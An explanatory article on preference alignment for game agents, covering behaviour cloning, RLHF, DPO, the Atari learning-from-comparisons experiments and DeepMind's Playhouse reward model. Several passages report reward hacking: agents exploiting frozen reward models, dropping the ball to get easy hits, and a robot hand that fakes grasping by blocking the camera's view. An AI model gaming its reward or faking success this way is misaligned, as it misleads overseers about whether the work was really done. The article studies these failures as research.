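# Preference alignment for game agents trained on recorded play

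## Agents trained on recorded play, and how language models are aligned

A game agent is a program that plays a video game in place of a person. One way to build an agent for a modern 3D game is to record people playing and train a neural network to imitate them. The resulting agent can run, aim and open doors much as a person would. It also picks up everything else in the recordings, including beginners' mistakes and the habits of players who spoil the match for others. Preference alignment is further training that uses judgements of the agent's behaviour, instead of a hand-written score, to try to make it do what a designer or instructor wants. Researchers tried this with deep neural networks on Atari games in 2017. Similar methods later became standard for language models such as ChatGPT, and people who build game agents have since adopted them from there.

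### What the agent sees and does

These agents usually take the game screen as input and output controller actions or keyboard and mouse actions. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a large agent from NVIDIA and several universities, with about 500 million parameters, trained on 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. It takes in one colour image of 256 by 256 pixels and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions, each consisting of 16 buttons (pressed or not) and four numbers for the joysticks. *Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) describes a much smaller agent for the shooter Quake. Ten times a second, it takes in four frames spanning 300 milliseconds and chooses which of 33 keys and three mouse buttons to hold and how far to move the mouse. A two-minute attempt takes 1,200 of these decisions.

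The policy is the network that turns what the agent has seen into its next action. It sees only part of the game world because the screen shows only what the camera faces. The image leaves out an enemy behind the player, or a switch the player pressed a minute ago. A longer memory can help, although Magne and colleagues found no benefit from showing their agent more than one past frame. They suggest that the current frame already contains enough information in the action games they used.

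Play data means recorded images of people playing and, where available, the buttons they pressed. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) points out that the internet is full of gameplay video, but very little of it comes with the keyboard and mouse actions. To recover the buttons, Magne and colleagues collected videos in which the player shows a small picture of the gamepad in a corner of the screen, and trained a second network to read the buttons off that picture. It read them correctly in about 96% of frames. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes another method, which uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from the frames which action the player took. Researchers train it on a small labelled set and use it to label the rest.

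### Behaviour cloning and its errors

Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the action that the human took. Its usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots, o_{t-H})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the play data, $a_t$ is the human's action at moment $t$, the $o$'s are the images up to that moment, and $H$ is how far back the policy's input goes. The loss at a given moment is about 0.1 if the policy gave the human's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave a probability of 0.1. The formula doesn't measure whether the agent wins or reaches a door. A language model learns to predict the next word with the same formula, with words in place of actions. The base agent is the policy produced by cloning on general play data.

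Cloning has a well-known weakness, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, using two games as examples. The policy trains on situations the human reached, but when it plays, its own actions determine what it sees next. A small mistake can take it somewhere the human rarely went, where it predicts worse, makes more mistakes and drifts further. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in the situations the human visited. Over $T$ steps of play, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes in expectation in the worst case, because each step carries a chance $\varepsilon$ of a mistake that can spoil up to $T$ later steps. With one error in a thousand and a minute of play at ten decisions a second, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.6 mistakes and the worst case, $T^2\varepsilon$,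 is 360.

In the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues found that more laps from a human expert did not reduce how often the cloned driver fell off the track. The laps were all alike, and none contained a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the expert (a planning program) always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario got stuck when he was right up against one. Their remedy was DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner plays, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with what it would have done, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to the data. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. DAgger needs an expert who remains available to answer, so it cannot be used with old recordings alone.

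How much this matters for large networks is in dispute. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the classic bound can be tightened for cloning with the logarithmic loss above. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert, the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task, and it need not grow at all if the total reward stays fixed. They also prove that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this. The kart result does not contradict them, since Ross and colleagues used a simple linear controller that probably could not represent the human driver. But recordings of thousands of players mostly fail the first condition, because different people do different things on the same screen. For experts whose choices vary, Foster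 and colleagues find that quadratic growth can remain.

The Quake agent appears to be a recent case of this weakness. Malyshau trained it on recordings drawn from a 474.7-hour set and ran two batches of 20 attempts at the first level. In all 40 attempts, the agent's position suggested that it had got through the opening door, the button room and the descent behind the gate, but it never finished the level. Longer training improved the prediction scores on held-out recordings without consistently improving play, so a low cloning loss is a poor guide to how the agent will play. Malyshau calls the failures consistent with the drift that Ross and colleagues described. This caution is justified, because an agent with 0.3 seconds of memory and no map could also get lost for other reasons.

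A second problem is that even a perfect clone will copy play the designer may not want. Suppose that at a fork 70% of the recorded players go left and 30% go right. The loss is lowest when the policy gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, so an agent that samples its actions from those probabilities will go right in about three attempts out of ten. If the designer wants it to go left, more recordings will not help, because they only make the estimate of the 70% more accurate. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, a study of the console game Bleeding Edge, that the agent also learns to imitate novice and malicious players. Magne and colleagues deliberately gathered videos from both casual and competitive players, which broadens the data but leaves open whose play the agent should copy.

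DAgger would not fix this. If the corrections come from the same mixed group of people, the agent learns to recover from its mistakes but still goes right three times in ten.

### How developers align language models

Language models have the same problem with text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should be able to describe it, but should not assert it in half of its answers about the subject.

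The standard procedure for aligning language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a small set of good answers. The developer then has the model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such preferences to score any answer. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher score) then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the stated aim of making the model act "in accordance with the user's intention".

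To get from "A is better than B" to a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Say A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. With equal scores it is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Only the gap counts: scores of 102 and 101 give 73% again, so a score means nothing on its own.

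Training the reward model minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The formula treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared score, which is a strong assumption when two designers want different things.

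The last stage looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The number $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, and the policy may otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

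This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy produces the desired behaviour 10% of the time, with a score of 1, and something else 90% of the time, with a score of 0. The desired behaviour rises to about 23% with $\beta = 1$, and to about 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. If the reference policy never produces the desired behaviour, its probability stays at zero for every $\beta$. In practice, too, this kind of training mostly strengthens what the model already does occasionally, so the original data still matters a great deal.

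Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the reward's designer did not want. With a learned reward model, it happens when the policy finds behaviour that the model scores too highly. Jelley and colleagues call it a common failure at this stage and list two responses: keeping the policy closer to the original one, or collecting new preferences on the unwanted behaviour and retraining the reward model. The second can take several rounds, and Meta used five versions of the reward model for Llama 2.

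Two reinforcement learning algorithms come up repeatedly. REINFORCE runs the policy and makes every action in an attempt more likely in proportion to the whole attempt's score. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) estimates how much better each action was than expected, and gives an update no further gain from changing that action's probability beyond a set limit, typically 10% or 20% in either direction.

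DPO, direct preference optimisation, skips both the separate reward model and the trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution above around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores, so when both answers belong to the same prompt the term cancels, and what remains is a loss for the policy itself:

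$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and gives most weight to the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of feedback for aligning language models. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) still call RLHF dominant for alignment, but they also describe feedback from other AI models and, for mathematics and code, rewards from a program that checks the answer. The closest equivalent to these program-checked rewards in a game is a coded reward, which a written rule computes from the game's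 state.

### From text to play

Jelley and colleagues carry the procedure over to game agents almost line by line.

| Language model | Game agent |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on text | Behaviour cloning on general play data |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | Further cloning on a small, selected set of attempts |
| Prompt | Opening observation, plus any earlier images and actions |
| Response | Trajectory: one attempt from start to finish |
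| A person compares two responses | A designer compares two attempts by the agent |
| Reward model built from the language model | Reward model built from the agent's own network |
| Reinforcement learning on generated text | Reinforcement learning in the running game |

A rollout is a trajectory produced by running the agent in the game. Rollouts are the first point at which the analogy with language models weakens. A language model can generate answers as fast as the hardware allows, but a modern console game often has to run in real time for the machine to render it, which makes every rollout slow. Magne and colleagues and Malyshau both pause the game's clock while the network computes. This keeps a slow network from reacting late, but it leaves open how well the same agent would play without the pauses.

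The world of a game is also partly random. When a language model picks a word, the new state is the old text plus that word. In a match, pressing the same buttons from the same starting point can lead to a win or a death, depending on what the opponents do. Luck therefore affects the preferences, and a clumsy attempt can be ranked above a skilful one. The randomness also breaks an assumption behind DPO's exact solution, which is that the policy can assign any probability to any complete response. An agent cannot do this for the course of a match, because it does not control its opponents.

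Two attempts at a game level are harder to compare than two answers to the same question, because the attempts can diverge within seconds. One may run into three enemies and the other into none, and a judge then has to decide which was better played. If each attempt lasts two minutes at ten decisions a second, the verdict is a single piece of information about some 2,400 decisions across both attempts, a problem that also affects long written answers.

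Judging an agent's play also takes longer than judging text. A reader can skim a reply, but watching two two-minute attempts at normal speed takes four minutes, so a thousand pairs would take about 67 hours. A coded rule can replace the person and produce synthetic preferences with almost no human effort, if somebody can write down what they want as a rule. Where that is easy, the case for learning from preferences is weaker.

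### Three things "following intent" can mean

Intent is what a designer or instructor wants done, and researchers have measured at least three different things under that heading.

Whether an agent completed its task is the easiest thing to check, since the game often records it. Malyshau counted a Quake level as finished only when the game moved on to the screen between levels. Where no such signal is available, people have to judge. Magne and colleagues had human evaluators decide whether their agent had succeeded at each of 30 tasks.

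*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) distinguishes a task from the way somebody prefers an agent to do it. In its example, the task is to clean a room, and a person may also have wishes about how that happens. The agents in that work learned through reinforcement learning to play in different styles on demand, in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and in parts of the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. The game's own record of success does little to show whether an agent played in the preferred way. An agent that wins every race by shoving other cars off the road has completed its task, and only the person with the preference can say whether that was acceptable.

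An agent may instead obey instructions given during play, such as "go back and open the other door". The judge then needs to know what the instructor said and when, because the right behaviour changes as new instructions arrive.

A language model's prompt usually contains a request, so preference training gives the model practice in doing what different people ask. A game agent's opening observation is an image of a starting point, with no request in it. Preference training on these images can fix one designer's wishes into the policy, and the agent will act on them every time it plays. To take instructions, the agent needs another input, either a sentence or a latent goal, which is a vector that specifies what the policy should do.

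## Rewards learned from human comparisons in Atari games, 2017–2018

Researchers used Atari games and simulated robots to work out how to train deep networks on human comparisons, two years before OpenAI tried the method on a language model. The Atari agents saw images of 84 by 84 pixels, chose from at most 18 actions and moved in two dimensions, so their scores are weak evidence about agents in modern 3D games. The experiments are still worth knowing as history, because later work on game agents kept the method and ran into several of the same problems.

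### A reward model trained on short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of play, far more than a person could score. They therefore collected a few thousand human judgements, trained a reward model on them and used it to score the rest of the play. They used no recorded human play, and their agents started from random actions.

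Three processes run at the same time. The policy plays the game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher scores from the reward model. A program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's play and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program drops pairs marked "can't tell". The reward model trains on the other answers collected so far, and the policy then learns from the updated scores.

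The reward model scores each moment in a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum of those scores. An Atari clip has 25 moments. If those in clip A score 0.04 higher on average than those in clip B, the sums differ by 1 and the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. The person gives only one answer about the 50 moments in both clips, so the model has to learn from many such answers which moments mattered. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. A single mistaken label therefore adds at most about 3.0 to the loss.

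For each Atari game, 500 comparisons of random play were collected before training, and the rest were collected at a falling rate while the agent learned. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that it gave enough weight to the agent's recent behavior.

### Results against the coded reward

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task or game needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play, and the clips that people compared made up roughly 0.5% of it.

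The contractors played each game for five minutes and then followed a written guide to good and bad play, so they had less freedom than the phrase "human preferences" suggests. In Pong, for example, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent and bad to let it past your own paddle. Christiano and colleagues measured success by the game's own score, which they had blacked out on the agent's screen. This made progress easy to measure, but it also meant that the main experiments tested whether people could convey a goal already coded into the game.

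On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the coded reward. In Atari, agents trained on synthetic preferences, which a program produced from the game's real score, came close to those trained on the coded reward in BeamRider and Pong, reached a similar level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human labels mostly did about as well as those trained on synthetic ones or slightly worse, though each human result comes from a single run. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the coded reward. An agent playing at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns a point, but the contractors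 also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

Three further experiments trained behaviours that no existing score rewarded, which is closer to what a game designer might want. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes of background confused it. One simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and another learned to do repeated backflips from 900 in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The evidence is weaker than for the scored games because the researchers gave the labels themselves and judged the results by watching.

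### Adding recorded human play

If an agent that starts from random play never leaves the first room, every pair of clips shows the same fruitless wandering, and the person has nothing useful to choose between. Comparisons are also slow, conveying a few hundred bits of information per hour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix both problems with demonstrations, using recordings of three to nine games by one expert game tester.

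"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) describes an agent whose policy was first trained on recordings of a tester's play, with a loss that pushes the estimated value of the tester's action above that of every other action. The researchers then ran this policy, collected 500 comparisons of its play, trained the reward model and trained the policy on the recordings again, now with rewards attached. Training continued for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, with new comparisons and a retrained reward model after every round. The loss on the tester's actions stayed in place throughout. In one variant, a program also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and labelled the tester's clip as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without any human labelling.

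Six of the nine games came from the earlier work. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. Most runs used synthetic preferences, with between 1,133 and 6,800 labels.

With about 1,000 comparison labels, the agents beat the imitation-only baseline in seven of the nine games, though elsewhere in the paper Ibarz and colleagues say their method was ahead in every game except Private Eye. In that game, adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also made labels from the recordings. The recordings helped most where exploration was hard. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, while adding a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, clearly improved performance. Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, but they lowered performance in Enduro,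 where the tester played rather poorly.

Beating a clone of the tester is easier than beating the tester. The table gives average scores for the tester and two agents. One agent was trained with recordings, automatic labels and 6,800 synthetic comparisons, and the other used the same algorithm with the game's real score as its reward.

| Game | Expert tester | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
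|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In six games, the agent scored well below the person whose recorded play it was first trained on, partly because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. A 10-point clip gets the same label whether it loses to an 11-point clip or a 100-point one. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to bring divers to the surface, the reward model failed to learn how much more this was worth than shooting enemies, and the agent never learned to resurface.

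### Reward models that stop learning

Both groups tested what happens when the reward model stops receiving new labels. Christiano and colleagues gave it all its labels at the start, 5,000 of them for Atari, and then trained the policy as usual, with poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. A program generated these labels from the real score, so human error cannot explain the failure.

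The more likely cause is that the policy changed while the reward model stayed the same. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that were absent from the early clips, where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the model can overestimate the reward in these situations, and the agent then learns whatever behaviour the error rewards. Behaviour cloning is affected by a similar drift, but here reinforcement learning actively pushes the policy towards the reward model's overestimates.

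A reward model that has only seen early play is easy to exploit, so Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test using reward models that had learned from the full set of labels. For each game, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than with ordinary training in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its real score collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising.

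Ibarz and colleagues trace part of this to timing. The learned reward mostly tracked the real one over about a minute of play, but less closely over a second or two. If the reward model gives reward slightly before the event that earns the points, an agent may be able to collect the reward repeatedly without completing the event. During ordinary training, such a trick shows up in the clips, the annotator marks it as worse, and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding it. They saw temporary drops of this kind in ordinary training, but lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

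Human annotators in this study labeled new clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds, so the policy could take more than a million steps between batches.

The experiment also does not show that frozen reward models fail in general. Six of the nine games showed no such collapse, and the new agents learned from scratch, with no KL penalty to keep them near behaviour covered by the reward model's training data.

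### Human judges and coded ones

Synthetic preferences are a best case, because the program labels comparisons using the same score that is later used to evaluate the agent. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on human labels scored higher than those trained on synthetic labels only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most other games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

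Labelling mistakes explain some of the gap. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong according to the game's score, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that annotators tried to teach the agent. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent learned to drop the ball sometimes to get an easy hit after the restart. The 2017 guide for Breakout had also put hitting the ball first. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

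Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases as misalignment with the real reward, which means judging what the agent should do solely by the game's score. That is debatable for deaths, since a designer might want an agent that stays alive. But presumably nobody wanted an explorer that stands still, so there the labels also failed to reflect what the annotators wanted.

People can also mistake a failure for a success. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. More labels would not have helped, because the evaluators were rewarding the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

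### What researchers took from the Atari work

By late 2018 the working view was that imitation gives an agent a starting point, comparisons can improve on it, and people must keep labelling new behaviour as the policy changes. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on learned rewards with feedback during training. They argued that even a perfect imitator can't outperform the people it copies, but that people can often judge results they could not produce. They were less sure about reward hacking, which they called possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

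*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first large test of these beliefs on text, found that the benefit of collecting labels during training depended on the task. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model with a KL penalty. Labels collected entirely in advance worked as well as labels collected during training when the model continued a story in a given style. Collecting labels during training did help when the model summarised Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred the summaries from that method in 64% of cases according to the results table, or 71% according to the introduction. Continuous collection also complicated the software and made bad labelling harder to catch, so Ziegler and colleagues proposed working in batches, freezing the reward model while the policy trains and collecting new labels before the next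 round.

OpenAI soon applied the method to larger models. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team kept the same order for games, with imitation first, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Jelley and colleagues took their comparison loss from the 2017 work but built the reward model on the agent's own network. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had found that copying weights from the policy into the reward model made training unstable.

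## Human feedback for an instructable agent in DeepMind's Playhouse, 2020–2022

Each Atari game has one goal and keeps score. When a person in a virtual house types "Bring food to the table so that we can eat", no score shows whether the agent did it, and the next instruction will be different. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked on this problem between 2020 and 2022. The team trained an agent to imitate recordings of people playing together, trained a reward model on about five million human judgements, and then used that model for reinforcement learning. In this work, intent means what the person giving instructions wants at that moment, and people judged whether the agent had done it.

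### Language games in a virtual house

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the team's first environment, the Playroom. Two players each steer a simple robot around rooms of toys and furniture that change with every episode. One player, the setter, receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looks around and types an instruction or question based on the prompt. The other player, the solver, carries out the instruction or answers the question. People played 610,608 of these language games, each lasting up to two minutes, and typed 320,144 different instructions.

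Many instructions were ambiguous. One setter was looking at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to it. The team counts this as a success, although the setter presumably meant the aeroplane. A program that checked whether the aeroplane had left the floor would have scored it as a failure.

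By 2021 the environment had grown into the Playhouse, which has several rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports 2.94 years of recorded play there, in five-minute episodes with about four instructions each.

### Imitation before feedback

Christiano and colleagues had trained their Atari agents starting from random play. The DeepMind team expected this to take far too long in the Playroom, where an untrained agent might succeed once in 1,000 attempts. The team therefore trained its agents to imitate human play first, so that people would later have both successes and failures to judge.

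Raters who watched videos of an agent trained only by cloning judged that it carried out 20% of instructions, against more than 90% for people. Additional training tasks, including one in which the network predicted whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, raised this to 37%. The team then added reinforcement learning with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish human play from the agent's. The agent earned reward when the discriminator classed its play as human, and success rose to 47%. Replaying recordings of setters during this training raised it to 57%.

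A discriminator needs no human judgements, but it rewards behaviour that resembles the recordings, which is only a proxy for doing what the setter asked. The 2021 agent, MIA (multimodal interactive agent), used neither a discriminator nor reinforcement learning. Trained only by cloning behaviour in the new Playhouse data and matching images to instructions, it succeeded more than 70% of the time with live human setters, which was 75% of the rate people achieved as solvers. The setters were not trying to make the agent fail.

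Prediction scores were again a poor measure of how well agents played. When the team stopped training at the lowest loss on held-out recordings, the agents always did worse with people than agents trained for longer. One reason, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), is that the loss gives a moment of doing nothing the same weight as the one grasp a task depends on.

DeepMind (2021) presented MIA as a starting point to refine with human feedback. That required a network that could judge the agent's behaviour, which the team had already found hard to build. In 2020 it had trained one on human verdicts of success and failure, using only episodes played by people. The network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 82% on new human episodes but 62% on episodes played by the best agent. Guessing would give 50%, and additional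 human raters reached about 90% across human and agent play. People had succeeded in 93% of the training episodes, so the network had few failures to learn from, and none of them were by an agent.

### Marking moments instead of comparing episodes

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues collected human judgements of the cloned agent's play. They recorded people giving it instructions, and also used recordings of people playing with people. In other episodes, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was failing, completed the task and handed control back. These episodes contain the agent's mistakes and a human correction of each one.

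Raters then watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint and could move backwards and forwards through them. They placed a positive mark where the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards it, and a negative mark where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the written guide suggested positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It suggested negative marks for picking up another object, wandering into the wrong room or knocking things over. Asking a relevant question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, counted as progress.

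The raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Each mark also records when something happened, unlike the comparisons of whole clips in Atari.

Abramson and colleagues chose marks because they found whole episodes too different to compare. In one episode, the setter may ask the solver to build a tower of books. In another, the setter may ask what colour a lamp is, in a house with a different layout. They considered starting two attempts from identical conditions, but this is often impractical for robots, and long interactions soon diverge anyway.

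The first of these reasons is weak for the Playhouse, because the simulator can restore a recorded starting point, and the training method depends on this. People could therefore have compared two attempts at the same replayed instruction. The second reason still applies, and marks have the practical advantage that one recording can produce many judgements without being paired with another.

Raters in the Playhouse had to mark what went well or badly, but the human takeovers could also have served as preferences without any marks. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does this for robots, treating the corrected movement as better than the one the robot had planned, either as a whole or at matching moments. This assumes the person intervened for a good reason.

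### The inter-temporal loss

A positive mark between two moments of an episode implies that the later moment is better. A negative mark implies that the earlier one was. Abramson and colleagues call these inter-temporal preferences, and they trained a reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry formula. The model assigns a utility $U(x_{\le t})$ to everything that has happened in the episode up to time $t$, including the images and the dialogue. For a preferred moment $p$ and another moment $q$ in the same episode, the loss is

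$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{\le p}) - U(x_{\le q})\big)$$

The equation in the paper's main text has different signs, but the pseudocode in its appendix agrees with this form.

Suppose a solver picks up the duck after 20 seconds, drops it at 30, picks it up again at 40 and puts it on the shelf at 55. A rater gives these events a positive, a negative and two more positive marks. Pairs of moments then lead to different training signals:

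| Moments compared | Marks between them | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s and 25 s | Positive | Utility at 25 s should be higher |
| 25 s and 35 s | Negative | Utility at 25 s should be higher |
| 35 s and 60 s | Two positive | Utility at 60 s should be higher |
| 10 s and 35 s | Positive and negative | None: the pair is left out |
| 45 s and 50 s | None | The two utilities should be close |

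The last row comes from an extra penalty on the squared difference between the two utilities. This penalty keeps the utility fairly flat between marks, so most of the change occurs near events that raters noticed.

The loss includes no comparisons between episodes, so utilities from different episodes are a poor guide to which solver did better. This isn't a problem here because the agent's reward depends only on changes in utility within an episode.

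More seriously, the reward model may learn to track elapsed time instead of progress. Later moments in a successful episode tend to be better, so a network could predict many marks correctly by letting utility rise with time. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that when elapsed time doesn't match the true state of a task, most of the robot progress models it covers follow elapsed time. Negative marks discourage this in the Playhouse, since the utility has to fall when the solver drops the duck.

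Abramson and colleagues also created examples of incorrect behaviour for the model to train on. For each training episode, with a probability of 0.33, they swapped the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode in the same batch. For example, a recording of somebody carrying a duck to a shelf might follow the question "How many candles are there?" Because of these mismatches, the model could not learn to score the movement correctly while ignoring the instruction. When the team replaced correct answers in a recording with wrong ones, the trained model's reward turned negative, though less so for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones.

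Abramson and colleagues started the reward model from the cloned agent's weights. Doing this had made training unstable in Atari, but they report no such instability. The reward model also continued to train on cloning and image–language matching, with each task's loss weighted the same as the preference loss.

### Why picking up and dropping an object earns nothing

The reward at each step is the change in utility:

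$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Adding up the rewards over an episode cancels every utility except the first and last, so the total is $U(x_T) - U(x_0)$. Suppose the utility is 0 with the duck on the floor, 1 with the duck in the solver's hand and 2 with the duck on the shelf. An agent that picks up the duck and drops it three times earns

$$+1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + 1 - 1 = 0$$

An agent that picks it up once and puts it on the shelf earns $1 + 1 = 2$. If the reward only counted one point for every positive event, the first agent would score higher, 3 to 2, and reinforcement learning would train it to keep fumbling.

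The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The team used a discount factor of 0.96, so each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 4%. A penalty ten steps later counts for $0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$, so picking up the duck and dropping it ten steps later has a discounted value of about 0.34. Holding on to it is worth 1, so dropping it is still worse. *World Potential Model* (2026) works through a similar case for a learned progress score. An agent that loses its progress for one step and then recovers it gets $\rho(1-\rho)$ less than an agent that keeps it, where $\rho$ sets how much later steps count. At $\rho = 0.96$, the difference is about 0.04.

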